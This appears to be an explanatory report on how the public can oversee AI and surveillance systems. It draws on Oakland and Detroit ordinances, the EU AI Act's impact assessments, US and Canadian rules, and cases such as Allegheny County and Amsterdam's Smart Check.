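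Organised groups can fill an open meeting with their supporters. In the city, a taxpayers' association might do this to demand a stricter score. Choosing participants by lot prevents this, but would also exclude claimants' organisations, which may know more about the score than any individual. A randomly chosen panel could hear such organisations as witnesses and let only its own members vote.

Organised groups may also have less influence than this objection assumes. While the European Commission was preparing the AI Act, 62 civil society organisations called for bans on several uses of AI. According to Green, the Commission's proposal allowed most of those uses and merely labelled them high-risk.

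Participation also takes time, often from people who have little to spare. Almost all the residents' representatives in Providence were attending three to five meetings a week. People in poor neighbourhoods also had to answer frequent surveys, and Arnstein quotes a woman who complained that "the surveyer gets $3 an hour, and my washing doesn't get done". Paying participants is the obvious remedy, though the city would have to make sure that the fee did not reduce anyone's benefits. Payment may not be enough, however. Fung argues that people are reluctant to make such sacrifices unless they are confident that their deliberations will lead to action.

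Delay is a stronger objection to reviewing some systems than others. If the council spends six months reviewing an AI assistant that would help caseworkers pay people sooner, claimants wait longer for their money. Six months without a fraud score might cost the city some overpayments, but would spare honest claimants false alarms. Green limits the delay by requiring approval only for high-stakes uses, and notes that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still make other improvements. The city could start by fixing its address register. Retraining is a harder problem. If the agency retrains the score every year and each version needs approval, the council may always be reviewing one. If only the first version needs approval, the agency may soon be using a score that nobody outside it has examined.

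Local wishes can conflict with equal treatment and minority rights. Residents might support a fraud score because it is hard on newcomers, and two cities that voted differently would treat identical claimants differently. The best reply is to exclude some matters from the vote. Green's bans on certain uses would do this, as would the right to go to court, one of Laux's principles. Within those limits, local differences in how a city checks claims are easier to defend than differences in who is entitled to a benefit.

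Participation has sometimes helped disadvantaged people. Fung credits Porto Alegre's assemblies with expanding sewer coverage from 45% to 98%. But after two decades of such experiments, Fung (2015) concluded in *Putting the Public Back into Governance* that efforts to increase social justice through participation faced the greatest obstacles, and that participation's effect on legitimacy was still unclear. PB Network's *Decaffeinated participation* quotes him as finding "no necessary bias toward social justice" in participatory budgeting, because many of those who spread it had other priorities. A claimants' panel in another city might therefore do little for claimants if the officials who set it up mainly wanted to save money.

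### A ladder and a cube

Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation in a US federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, ranked participation on a ladder of eight rungs, according to how much power it gives people. The lowest two, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. The city would be on these rungs if it put claimants on a committee to win their support, or answered their complaints with classes on managing money.

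The next three rungs up are informing, consultation and placation, which she calls tokenism. A leaflet about the fraud score would be informing, and a survey would be consultation. Placation would give claimants seats on a committee that may advise the agency but not decide. The top three rungs are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. In a partnership, claimants could negotiate with the agency over the threshold. With delegated power they would hold most of the votes, and with citizen control they would run the scheme.

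Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder was a simplification, writing that there might be 150 rungs in real life and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. Fung objects that the ladder combines a measure of influence with the assumption that more is better, when in some contexts people should only advise. The criticism is fair, although Arnstein accepted informing and consultation as legitimate steps towards fuller participation and objected to officials who stopped there.

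Fung replaces the ladder with three separate dimensions, which he draws as a cube. The first is who participates, which ranges from a few experts to the whole public. The second is how participants communicate and decide. Most people at a public hearing only listen and a few state their views, while other forums give participants background material and ask them to work towards a decision. The third is how much authority participants have, which ranges from only learning something to making decisions that officials must carry out. In between, they may influence public opinion, advise officials or govern jointly with them.

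He concludes that no single design can serve legitimacy, justice and effectiveness at once. Chicago's police meetings, for example, relied on a few residents who gave many hours a month, but fair decisions often require many people with different perspectives.

### Four questions for any scheme

The ladder and the cube suggest four questions to ask of any scheme for public oversight: who takes part, what they can see, what they can change, and at what stage.

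The first and third come directly from Fung's dimensions, and the third is also what the ladder measures. What people can see is part of how they communicate, because they can deliberate only about options they know of. Arnstein found that poor mothers often said in surveys that they wanted playgrounds, not knowing that a free health insurance plan might have been available instead. In the city, claimants might ask for a politer letter about held payments if nobody told them the council could raise the threshold or abandon the score.

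Arnstein noted that people who receive information late in planning have little chance to influence the result, though neither typology treats the stage at which people participate as a separate dimension. When residents at a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, asked why they had played no part in drafting a grant proposal, the director replied that they would be deeply involved once the money arrived. The same thing happens with AI, where most participation comes after developers have made the core design decisions, according to research by Delgado and others that Elmqvist and colleagues cite.

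The answers for Green's two procedures and for people's councils show how much these schemes differ:

| | Council approval | Notice and comment | People's council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Councillors, with residents at an open meeting | Anyone who sends a comment | People whom machine decisions affect |
| What they can see | The agency's published report | The agency's published proposal and reasons | Their own experience, and whatever the agency discloses |
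| What they can change | Councillors can refuse the system; residents can only persuade them | Commenters can ask for changes, but the agency decides | They can contest decisions, but have no binding power unless a law grants it |
| At what stage | Before use | Before use | Before or after use |

### An atlas of 131 projects

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) maps 131 participatory AI projects around the world. Each project had to use AI and give affected people, community representatives or frontline workers a documented way to influence decisions about it, so user testing without such influence did not count.

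Communities led 39 of the projects. Another 26 used co-design, in which participants help to shape a system, and 22 used participatory governance. Six were public consultations, six were participatory audits, and three used co-governance. The remaining 29 fell into other categories.

A project could involve people at more than one stage. Most often this was problem formulation (85 projects), followed by governance (72), evaluation (57), data collection (37), deployment (33) and design (24). Far fewer projects involved people in training a model (16) or developing one (9). The cost of the largest models partly explains this. Elmqvist and colleagues argue that no community process could realistically overcome the barriers of money and scale, but they see more scope for participation in adapting such models to local uses.

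The finding that participation usually comes late is compatible with the 85 projects that involved people in formulating the problem, because the samples are different. Delgado and others studied published research and interviewed practitioners, while the atlas leaves out projects that gave participants no influence. The atlas also relies on public documents, often the projects' own, and does not score the quality of participation, so a project may count under problem formulation even if its participants changed very little.

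Mushkani warns that the atlas is not a census, so its counts don't measure how common each kind of participation is. The searches were mainly in English and German, and 71 of the projects are in four countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya. A city with a communications office is also much easier to find than a tenants' group that never publishes its minutes. Mushkani marked 24 entries for further review because it was uncertain whether they belonged.

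## Public approval before a system is used

The Cambridge ordinance that Green recommends is one of several American local laws known as Community Control Over Police Surveillance, or CCOPS. Under these laws, a city department must get the elected council's approval before it acquires surveillance technology, and the council must hear from the public before deciding. The campaign for these laws began in 11 cities with the support of 17 national organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), according to the ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort Launches*. By January 2022, seven places in California and fifteen elsewhere had adopted such a law, according to the campaign fact sheet *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022).

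The laws apply to surveillance technology rather than to AI as such, but they cover facial recognition, licence-plate readers and software that forecasts crime. A benefits fraud score would be a borderline case. Oakland's definition includes software that mainly analyses electronic information about individuals, but its examples are nearly all police tools.

### From proposal to annual report

Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) applies when police in the California city want a new system of cameras that read licence plates. Before they apply for a grant or invite a company to make an offer, they must notify the chair of the city's Privacy Advisory Commission, a body of volunteers. The chair then puts the plan on the agenda of the commission's next meeting. The ACLU's *CCOPS Model Bill* (2024) is stricter and requires the council's approval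 before a department seeks the money. The timing matters because a council that has already won a grant must give up the money if it refuses the cameras.

The police then write an impact report and a use policy. The report explains how the cameras work, what they cost, how they might affect civil liberties, what alternatives the police considered, and how the cameras have performed elsewhere. The policy sets legally enforceable rules on who may search the data and for what purposes, and on how long the police may keep it.

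The commission discusses both documents in public and recommends that the council adopt, change or reject the policy. If it doesn't do so within 90 days, the police can go to the council without its recommendation, so the commission cannot block a proposal by delaying.

The council then votes at a public meeting. Councillors must consider the commission's advice before they vote. They may approve the cameras only if they find that the community would gain more than it loses, that people's rights and liberties would stay protected, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well.

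A year later the police report on how they used the cameras, who they shared data with, what residents complained about, what audits found and, based on crime statistics, what effect the cameras may have had. The commission makes another recommendation, and the council weighs the benefits and costs again. If the council reverses its earlier finding, the police must stop using the cameras.

Residents and commissioners therefore only advise, and elected councillors hold all the binding power. On Arnstein's ladder, the commission would be on the rung she called placation, though it has the advantage of advising the council rather than the department that wants the equipment.

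The test leaves councillors a lot of discretion. A recovered car and a record of where thousands of innocent people drove can't be measured in the same unit, so two honest councillors can weigh them differently. The question about alternatives is more demanding. If a city had to defend its fraud score this way, a councillor could ask whether correcting the address register would prevent as many overpayments, and the agency would have to answer.

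### Oakland's volunteers

In 2013 Oakland was quietly planning a surveillance hub called the Domain Awareness Center. It would have combined plate readers, gunshot detectors, facial recognition software and more than 700 cameras, some of them in schools and public housing. Residents and civil liberties groups objected, and the city council restricted the hub to the port and airport. In January 2016 the council also set up a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission. The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) describes the commission's early years.

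The commission has nine seats: one for each of the city's seven districts, one for the at-large council member and one for the mayor. Its members have mostly been privacy advocates, technologists and lawyers, according to the Policing Project's *Oakland Prioritizes Front-End Accountability on Privacy and Surveillance*. Their expertise helps them question a vendor's claims, but it also means the public is represented mainly by specialists, who are not necessarily the people whose cars the police scan most often.

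The commission had some early successes. At its second meeting, a deputy police chief explained publicly for the first time how the department used cell-site simulators, devices that locate phones by imitating a phone mast. The police had used them since 2006. The commission drafted a policy requiring warrants and yearly reports, and the council adopted it. The commission also uncovered a little-known agreement between the police and the federal immigration agency ICE, which the council later ended. It spent 18 months developing the surveillance ordinance, which the council passed unanimously in May 2018 (City of Oakland, *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance Approved by City Council*, 2018).

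Oversight of license plate readers went much worse. The police had 35 readers mounted on patrol cars, and Brian Hofer, who chaired the commission, had been asking since 2019 for records of how officers used the data. The department told him to file a public records request like anyone else, and when he did, he still did not get everything. In February 2021 the commission recommended that the city suspend the readers for two years. A council committee instead ordered the police to hand over the documents.

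At a hearing that August, the police produced reports for 2019 and 2020 and admitted they had never completed audits for the previous three years. They also acknowledged keeping scans for two years, although their policy limited this to six months. The records showed that the FBI had more access to the data than the policy allowed. In September, Hofer sued the city as an individual and as director of Secure Justice, a civil rights and technology group. He alleged that the police and the city attorney had broken the ordinance and the state's public records law by withholding documents, and he asked the court to order the police to destroy old scans.

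Hofer could sue because Oakland's ordinance lets any person go to court over a violation. Without that clause, Hofer, the chair of an official oversight body, would have had to rely on the records law alone. Anyone the city surveils in violation of the rules can also claim at least $1,000 in damages, and a winning plaintiff recovers legal fees.

Joe DeVries, the city's chief privacy officer, blamed missteps and misunderstandings about what departments had to bring to the commission and when. He did not think they were trying to thwart it. Either way, the commissioners have jobs elsewhere and depend on the departments they review for information. In 2021 they had no lawyer of their own, no inspector to examine documents, and no dedicated staff apart from DeVries, who had other duties. Seattle, by contrast, had a privacy staff of 18, with three people working full time on its surveillance ordinance,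 but no permanent civilian commission.

Hofer told GovTech that volunteers can be more independent and more willing to resist the city's proposals. But he came to doubt that the model could work "at all without an inspector general", an official with the power and time to examine raw data. This seems right, at least for systems whose faults show up only in records that residents can't see, such as the log of who searched a camera's data.

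Filling the seats has also been a problem. Two of the nine were vacant in September 2025, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025). The commission's *July 2 Privacy Advisory Commissions Agenda* (2026) shows that only five members voted in June 2026, when they accepted a report on footage from illegal-dumping cameras without discussion.

### How often review changes the outcome

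Outright refusals are rare. By January 2022, councils and county boards under the seven Californian ordinances had permanently rejected only one proposal between them, and none had ordered a department to stop using equipment it already had. They had sent several other proposals back for more analysis or changes, and they usually approved a use policy with several amendments. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* also counts more than 130 technologies with a policy in Santa Clara County and about ten in each of the other six places. If each technology counts as one proposal, roughly one in 190 was rejected.

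The fact sheet gives no separate figure for Oakland. It was meant to persuade Portland, Oregon, to adopt a similar law, and presenting the small number of refusals as proof that the process was practical served that purpose. The low count also leaves out anything a department did not propose because it expected to lose, and technologies that cities banned in advance. Oakland banned facial recognition in 2019, and in 2021 it extended the ban to other ways of identifying people remotely and to predictive policing.

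The commission's influence comes largely from the value of its endorsement. A manager in Oakland's transportation department said that its approval helped his proposals "sail through the City Council with unanimous votes", and that its questions made his staff address things they might have overlooked. A department that wants quick approval therefore has a good reason to accept the commission's amendments. The commission has little influence when the police want something badly enough to go ahead without its endorsement.

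Oakland police began using fixed plate-reading cameras from Flock Safety in 2024, and in 2025 they wanted to expand the system and add feeds from private cameras. The city's privacy commission voted 4–2 against the new use policy, according to Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*. Hofer and another member then resigned over what they saw as a growing emphasis on mass surveillance by both the commission and the council, Local News Matters reported. In November a council committee failed to pass the plan under pressure from residents, and Hofer sued the city again that week, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025).

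In December the full council approved it anyway, voting 7–1 for a $2.25 million contract covering nearly 300 cameras (Gokhale, 2025, *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network*). By late August 2026 the city had still not signed the contract, according to *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026).

On plate readers, the commission twice gave advice that would have stopped or limited the police, and councillors twice declined to follow it. The ordinance was written to let elected members make the decision, so these votes do not mean that it failed. The seven who voted yes did so publicly, knowing the commission's objections, and voters can hold it against them. But in this case oversight came mostly from elected representatives, and little of it came from the affected people themselves.

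### Detroit's contract, vote and ordinance

Detroit bought a facial recognition system before it passed legislation on the technology. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) recounts that the city's police signed a contract with DataWorks Plus in 2017 without public input or the council's approval. The police connected the system to Project Green Light, a network of cameras at businesses such as petrol stations and liquor stores.

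When the contract came before Detroit's city council in September 2020, opponents had been organising for years. Tawana Petty, a local activist, told councillors that the technology was racially biased and that predominantly white cities were banning it while Detroit used it on its mostly Black residents. Councilmember James Tate said he believed victims of crime wanted the police to have every available tool. The council renewed the contract. Pandey and Saxena, who argue that agencies record public input in forms that cannot constrain them, object that the council treated Petty's charge of racial injustice as one preference to weigh against another. Tate's concern for victims was a legitimate reason to vote yes, but it did not address Petty's charge.

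In 2021 Detroit's city council passed the Community Input Over Government Surveillance ordinance. A department that wants to use a surveillance technology must now publish a report on the technology's purpose, data and effects on civil rights at least 14 days before any hearing, and the council must hold hearings and vote. Detroit has no equivalent of Oakland's commission, although its Board of Police Commissioners has a role in auditing surveillance data. Petty had supported an earlier draft of the ordinance but withdrew her support, saying the police had obtained too many exemptions.

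The local news site BridgeDetroit found that the law was working poorly by late 2023. It could not find any of the required annual reports online, and the police department's most recent one was from 2019. Tate had asked the police for data on ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire, and was still waiting a month later. Even a published report didn't always inform the debate. When the police sought $5 million for plate readers, they explained in their report that the cameras could not be used for traffic enforcement, yet almost every resident who spoke in favour thought the cameras would reduce speeding.

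A dispute over ShotSpotter also tested whether the courts would enforce the ordinance. Detroit had bought the system in 2020, and in 2022 the police asked to extend and expand it. After several meetings, the council approved the extension on 27 September. The police report appeared on the city's website the next day. Residents sued, and the city replied that it didn't need to follow the new procedure for technology it already had.

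The Michigan Court of Appeals rejected that argument in *Eagan v City of Detroit* (2025). It held that an earlier approval counts only if the council gave it under the ordinance. The new contracts therefore needed a report, and the city had repeatedly missed the deadline. The judges wrote that officials may not dismiss such safeguards as "mere technicalities", but they also credited the police with meaningful public outreach. They said it was "not at all clear" that the violation had any remedy and left that question to the trial court. BridgeDetroit reported that the city's top lawyer maintained the ruling did not void the use of ShotSpotter.

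Detroit's ordinance, unlike Oakland's, has no clause allowing people to sue, so the plaintiffs had to show that the sensors affected them differently from other residents. They succeeded because some of them lived in a precinct where the microphones were operating.

| | Oakland | Detroit |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian review before the vote | Privacy Advisory Commission, which advises | No dedicated commission |
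| What the council must find | Benefits outweigh costs; rights are safe; no less harmful or cheaper alternative is as effective | Benefits outweigh costs; rights are safe; no discriminatory use or disparate impact |
| Meaning of "exigent circumstances" | Defined in the ordinance | Not defined |
| Right to sue | Anyone may sue; people unlawfully surveilled can claim damages | No express right |

Detroit's council voted on ShotSpotter again on 30 June 2026, the day the $7 million expansion contract was due to expire. After emotional public comment, it approved a nine-month extension by 5 votes to 4 (Friel and Murphy, 2026, *Detroit City Council approves 9-month ShotSpotter extension after heated 5-4 vote*). The short extension gives opponents another chance in 2027.

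### Emergency exceptions

The police have a good case for some exception. Suppose somebody abducts a child, and a neighbouring force offers to lend a device that can locate the kidnapper's phone. Oakland's commission may take 90 days to consider a proposal, and Detroit's police must publish a report two weeks before the first hearing. Either delay would be too long to help the child, and a public debate about the device might warn the kidnapper. Even EFF, a digital rights group that campaigns for these laws, accepts a narrowly written emergency exemption.

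Pandey and Saxena discuss a contested exception for "exigent circumstances", which their introduction places in Oakland and their case study in Detroit. Both cities' ordinances contain one, but they differ a good deal. Pandey and Saxena quote Petty's criticism of the Detroit exception. In BridgeDetroit's *Detroiters get oversight of surveillance technology, but is it enough?*, she objected that the police would define the term themselves and that the council could approve its use in closed session. She called this "a predictable slippery slope". Other critics feared that the police would treat a protest as an emergency, according to WXYZ's *Facial recognition controversy*. Mary Sheffield, who sponsored the Detroit ordinance, conceded that it contained compromises but considered it a step in the right direction.

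Oakland's ordinance does define the term. The police must believe in good faith that they need the technology because of an emergency involving death or serious physical injury, or the imminent destruction of evidence about either. They may use it only for that emergency and must stop when it ends. They must discard data irrelevant to an ongoing investigation and report to the commission at its next meeting. They must also return any equipment within seven days unless they submit it for ordinary approval or the council grants more time.

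These limits address most of Petty's objection without hampering a rescue. The police must still judge for themselves whether an emergency exists, but they have to explain that judgment afterwards to people who can recommend a response.

A separate clause in Oakland's ordinance is harder to defend. It lets police use unapproved technology at events of 10,000 people or more that could attract national media attention and where an emergency might reasonably occur. A large demonstration could easily qualify before anything had gone wrong, so critics' fear about Detroit's vague wording applies to Oakland's ordinance too, even though its wording is precise. Police usually have weeks of notice before a big event, which is enough time to ask the council.

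### An English ethics committee

In the West Midlands of England, the police force and the region's elected police and crime commissioner set up a data ethics committee in 2019. Its independent members review the force's data projects, including tools that predict crime, and can advise the force to change or abandon a project. The committee publishes its minutes, but the chief constable makes the final decision. In 2020 the committee unanimously rejected a tool for predicting serious violence after the developers found a coding error that had made their earlier accuracy figures far too high.

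The committee has less formal power than Oakland's commission, because it advises the head of the organisation that wants the tool, and the force can proceed without a vote by an elected council. But the committee could examine a model's accuracy while the developers were still working on it, whereas Oakland's commissioners spent two years asking for records of a system already in use. Seeing a system's faults early can be as useful as having a formal role in the procedure, provided the police want the advice.

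### Plate readers and the power to say no

In 2026 several American councils used their power to reject plate readers. Albany, a small city near Oakland, rejected a new contract for them in September, amid worries about privacy and immigration enforcement. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) notes that the contract would have reduced the number of cameras. In October a council committee in San Diego voted to end the city's use of Flock's readers. The decision needed the full council's approval and the mayor could veto it, according to *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock* (Bowen, 2026). *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that the full council voted against the cameras on 16 November.

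San Diego had its own reasons to be wary. In 2016 it installed streetlights that could record video and audio, and told taxpayers to expect energy savings of $2.8 million a year. The costs were double the projection.

Other cities now put more decisions before elected members. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, any expansion or renewal of the police's license plate readers now needs a review and the approval of the elected city commission, according to Wheaton's *Grand Rapids announces new oversight rules for police license plate reader cameras* (2026). Reviewing renewals is useful because the commission can look at what the cameras did rather than what the vendor promised. Kalamazoo, also in Michigan, now requires public review of certain surveillance contracts regardless of price. Officials could previously approve contracts of up to $100,000 alone, according to Public Media Network's *Kalamazoo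 City Commission Adopts New Public Review Requirement for Surveillance Technology* (2026). That threshold would have exempted a set of fingerprint scanners that Detroit bought for $64,650 in 2023.

Approving a system does not guarantee that its users will follow the conditions. San Francisco tightened its rules on license plate readers in October 2026, but similar existing laws had already failed to prevent questionable searches, and a privacy advocate called the changes "performative" (Sturm, 2026, *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’*). The city's contract with Flock is up for renewal in February 2027 (KQED, 2026, *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts*).

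The public can also vote to weaken these laws. In March 2024 San Francisco's voters passed Proposition E, which allows the police to use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a use policy for approval. If the reason for requiring prior approval is that residents should have a say, then it matters that residents may prefer a weaker requirement. The people the police watch most closely may be a minority of voters.

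An American city gets its powers from its state, which can generally pass a law that overrides, or pre-empts, a local ordinance. Pandey and Saxena note that some jurisdictions have moved to pre-empt local review of AI infrastructure altogether. A state may reasonably want the same rules everywhere, but pre-emption moves the decision from a city hall, where residents can speak for a few minutes, to a legislature that may be hours away. If a state required every city to use the same fraud score, a city council could still hold hearings, but its vote could not stop the system.

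## Impact assessments and consultation with affected people

Few elected councils vote on individual AI systems. More often, the organisation that wants to use a system decides for itself after writing an impact assessment, a study of whom the system may harm and how the organisation will limit that harm. The organisation may consult affected people, which means letting them comment while it prepares the assessment, but it still makes the decision.

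For the fraud score, the benefits agency would first describe the score's purpose and how caseworkers will use it. It would list the groups that the score might disadvantage, such as people who have recently moved, and ask some of them how a held payment would affect them. It could do this through a survey, a public meeting or interviews with claimants' organisations. If several claimants said they would miss the rent within a week, the agency could record this as a risk and add a safeguard, such as releasing any payment that a caseworker has not reviewed within three days. The finished assessment should set out the risks and safeguards and name the official who decided to go ahead.

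An agency could also skip the survey, or run it and ignore the answers. Whether that would break any rule depends on the country.

### Article 27 of the AI Act

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. The benefits agency would have to describe how it will use the score, how often and for how long, who is likely to be affected, and what harm they might suffer. It would also have to explain its human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It would then have to send the results to the national authority that enforces the Act, but would not need approval. Article 27 itself does not require the agency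 to publish the assessment.

The article does not require the agency to speak to claimants. Only Recital 96 suggests doing so, and it is part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which is not binding by itself. It says that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations "where appropriate", to collect information for the assessment. This reasoning relies on affected people knowing things officials don't, and it does not entitle claimants to a share in the decision or even to a reply.

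The list in Article 27 also omits whether the agency should use the system at all. The Spanish consumer federation CECU (2025) wants assessments to cover that question and alternatives to AI, and wants affected groups to be able to halt deployment. The European network of national human rights institutions, ENNHRI (2025), asks for less but calls stakeholder engagement "essential".

EU lawmakers amended the article in 2026 as part of a package of changes. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticises the package for weakening the AI Act. Many agencies must already write a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, and the AI Act originally said that the rights assessment should "complement" it. An agency may now refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them into the rights assessment, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text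 shows. This avoids duplicate work, but an agency might then describe carefully how it stores claimants' addresses and say little about what happens to a family whose payment stops.

However, the older law, the GDPR, is stronger on consultation. Under Article 35, an organisation "shall seek the views" of the people whose data it uses, or of their representatives, where appropriate. An agency that did so could also use claimants' views in its rights assessment.

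The wording of the template questionnaire that the European Commission's AI Office has to provide is important because a busy agency will answer the questions in front of it. If the form has no question about what claimants said, many agencies probably won't ask them. In a 2025 proposal, the Commission listed guidelines containing such a template among those it was preparing. ENNHRI asked it to consult the public on the template too. Other models include ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which takes public authorities through five phases, and *Proposing PaFRIA*, which builds participation into the whole process.

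### American and Canadian rules

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for federal agencies. Its current memorandum, M-25-21 of 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. OMB presumes that systems for detecting fraud in government services are high-impact, so a federal agency using a score like the city's would normally have to write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, expected benefits, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.

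Separately, agencies must "provide an option" for users and the public to submit feedback, where appropriate, and must use that feedback to inform their decisions. A comment box on a website could be enough. OMB recommends public hearings and other methods but does not require them. It also does not require agencies to seek out the people a system affects, reply to them, or include their comments in the impact assessment.

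The previous memorandum, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024), required more of agencies. Under it, agencies using AI that affected people's rights "must consult affected communities". OMB recognised that an agency cannot realistically consult a person it suspects of fraud, and suggested consulting a representative group instead. If feedback convinced an agency that a system would do more harm than good, the agency "should not use the AI". The 2025 version omits that sentence and no longer lists federal employees' unions among the groups to approach. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes the newer approach as more flexible and driven by agencies.

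M-25-21 also exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from its minimum practices, though agencies should still follow them where practicable. Agencies have good reason to try a system on a few people before using it on everyone, but feedback should not be optional during a pilot, because that is when the system is easiest to change.

Canada uses a questionnaire to place federal systems on one of four levels. It covers a system's risks and the measures to reduce them, including whom the department has consulted. If the answers about these measures earn at least 80% of the available points, the department may deduct 15% from its risk score. A system with a risk score of 55% would then drop from level III to level II, which under the original directive meant that a human no longer had to make the final decision. Consultation is only one of many measures that count, but it can help a department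 qualify for less human oversight. A department that consulted nobody outside government would lose points but could still go ahead.

| | Must the organisation consult affected people? | Does it owe them an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 27 | No; a recital suggests it | No |
| M-24-10 (US, 2024, replaced) | Yes, for AI that affects rights | No, but it had to use feedback in its decisions |
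| M-25-21 (US, 2025) | No; it must offer a way to comment, where appropriate | No, but it must use feedback in its decisions |
| Canada's questionnaire | No; consultation earns points | No |

Canadian departments must publish their assessment results, so outsiders can at least see what a department wrote about consultation. All four rules are weaker than notice and comment, which does entitle people to a response.

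### Whom developers involve

By the time an agency assesses a system, its vendor has usually made the main design choices. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) examined whether developers consult anyone before making these choices. The researchers first read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the United Nations, the European Commission and Amnesty International. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance decision-making power, and 15 recommended it to let the public scrutinise AI systems.

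They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Of those surveyed, 32% said that their system affected people who do not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. Similarly, 28% said that their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. The 32% is about 42 respondents and the 11% about 14. Even if all 14 were among the 42, two-thirds of those who said that their system affected non-users had not involved any.

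Many more respondents (58%) involved typical users. The most common reasons for involving anyone were to understand people's needs and concerns and to make the product easier to use. Only 11% wanted to give affected people some control. Kallina and colleagues conclude that developers mostly involve people who matter to revenue.

Outsiders also tended to become involved late, often to test a prototype. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives together with its users or other affected people. One described pressure from management to "get the answers that we want".

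Most respondents came from a paid research platform, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. The survey found no significant evidence that developers were more likely to involve groups they expected to affect, but with so few cases it could easily have missed a real difference. The interviewees had volunteered and mostly seemed to favour wider involvement. Less interested developers probably consult fewer people.

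### Allegheny County's six meetings

Public agencies have more reason to consult the people they affect, but they may instead consult people who work with them. Allegheny County uses a screening tool to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. In a 2019 FAQ, the county said community engagement had been "a priority" throughout the project. It reported six meetings about the tool, including three early ones to get feedback from "key external stakeholders".

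Pandey and Saxena identified these stakeholders from a separate evaluation, which named county staff and managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Families whose records the tool uses do not appear as participants in any of the documents that Pandey and Saxena studied. Service providers know a good deal about families in difficulty, but they cannot themselves be investigated on the basis of the score.

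According to the evaluation, people at the meetings asked whether the tool would collect new data on families, and presenters answered that it used only data the county already had. This may have reassured people about privacy, but it did not address a more basic objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign that parents are dangerous. Researchers who spoke to affected families documented that objection in 2019. One of them, Rhema Vaithianathan, had also led the report on the tool's development, so someone close to the project knew of the objection, though perhaps only after the tool was in use. Pandey and Saxena found no official document in which the county considered it, even to reject it.

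The county had commissioned an ethical review, which found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument. The families' objection is such an argument, because if the authorities remove poor children from home more readily than others in similar danger, a tool that accurately predicts removals will reproduce that pattern. Its accuracy doesn't measure whether the removals were fair.

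Some parents may have attended the other three meetings, about which the FAQ gives few details. If they did, the county's records do not show what they said, so nobody can check whether it made any difference.

### The claimants' council in Amsterdam

Amsterdam consulted benefit recipients about Smart Check, a system it wanted to use to select welfare applications for closer investigation. The developers worked hard to make the system fair, leaving out nationality, gender and age and testing early versions for bias. The city presented the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. Members opposed the project itself as well as details of the model, but the city went ahead with a pilot.

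Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project in 2025 and reported that an early version of the model had wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers adjusted the weights of the training data, and the gap shrank in tests. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead. The model was also no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate, and the city abandoned it.

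Amsterdam deserves credit for testing the model on a limited scale and stopping when the results were bad, since many agencies do neither. But had the model worked, the city would presumably have kept it despite the council's objection. Better statistics would not have satisfied people who did not want an algorithm to pick them out as suspects. The city was entitled to reject the council's advice, which was not binding. This left claimants who objected on principle with no way to stop the project, although poor test results could end it within a few months.

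### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena argue that institutions keep the public input that fits their forms, such as attendance figures and worries about data security, but lose the input that would limit them most, especially demands not to use a system. They call this the legibility trap, after the political scientist James Scott's account of how states simplify society to administer it.

Suppose the city's assessment form has one column for risks and another for safeguards. At a meeting, a claimant says, "You shouldn't be scoring us at all." The official taking notes has to fit this into the form, so she writes "concern about transparency" in the first column and "information leaflet" in the second. The completed form doesn't record the claimant's demand that the city stop scoring people.

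The official in this example has not lied or tried to silence anybody. This distinguishes the trap from participation-washing, in which an organisation uses consultation to make a decision look more legitimate than it is. According to Pandey and Saxena, the trap occurs when an agency can account only for what it has recorded, somebody sets the categories before the first meeting, and the strongest objections fall outside them. Friendlier meetings would not help, because the agency would still use the same form.

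The two researchers drew their evidence from 22 documents: eight on Allegheny's tool, seven on facial recognition in Detroit and seven on Oakland's surveillance ordinance. Most are official, such as contracts, policies and evaluations, but the set also includes community groups' documents and news reports. Both researchers coded every document. They noted whether the public's voice appears as a quotation, a paraphrase or a number, what words describe its contribution, and what words justify the decision. They also noted where the public's input appears in each document, and compared the document with other records to see what it leaves out.

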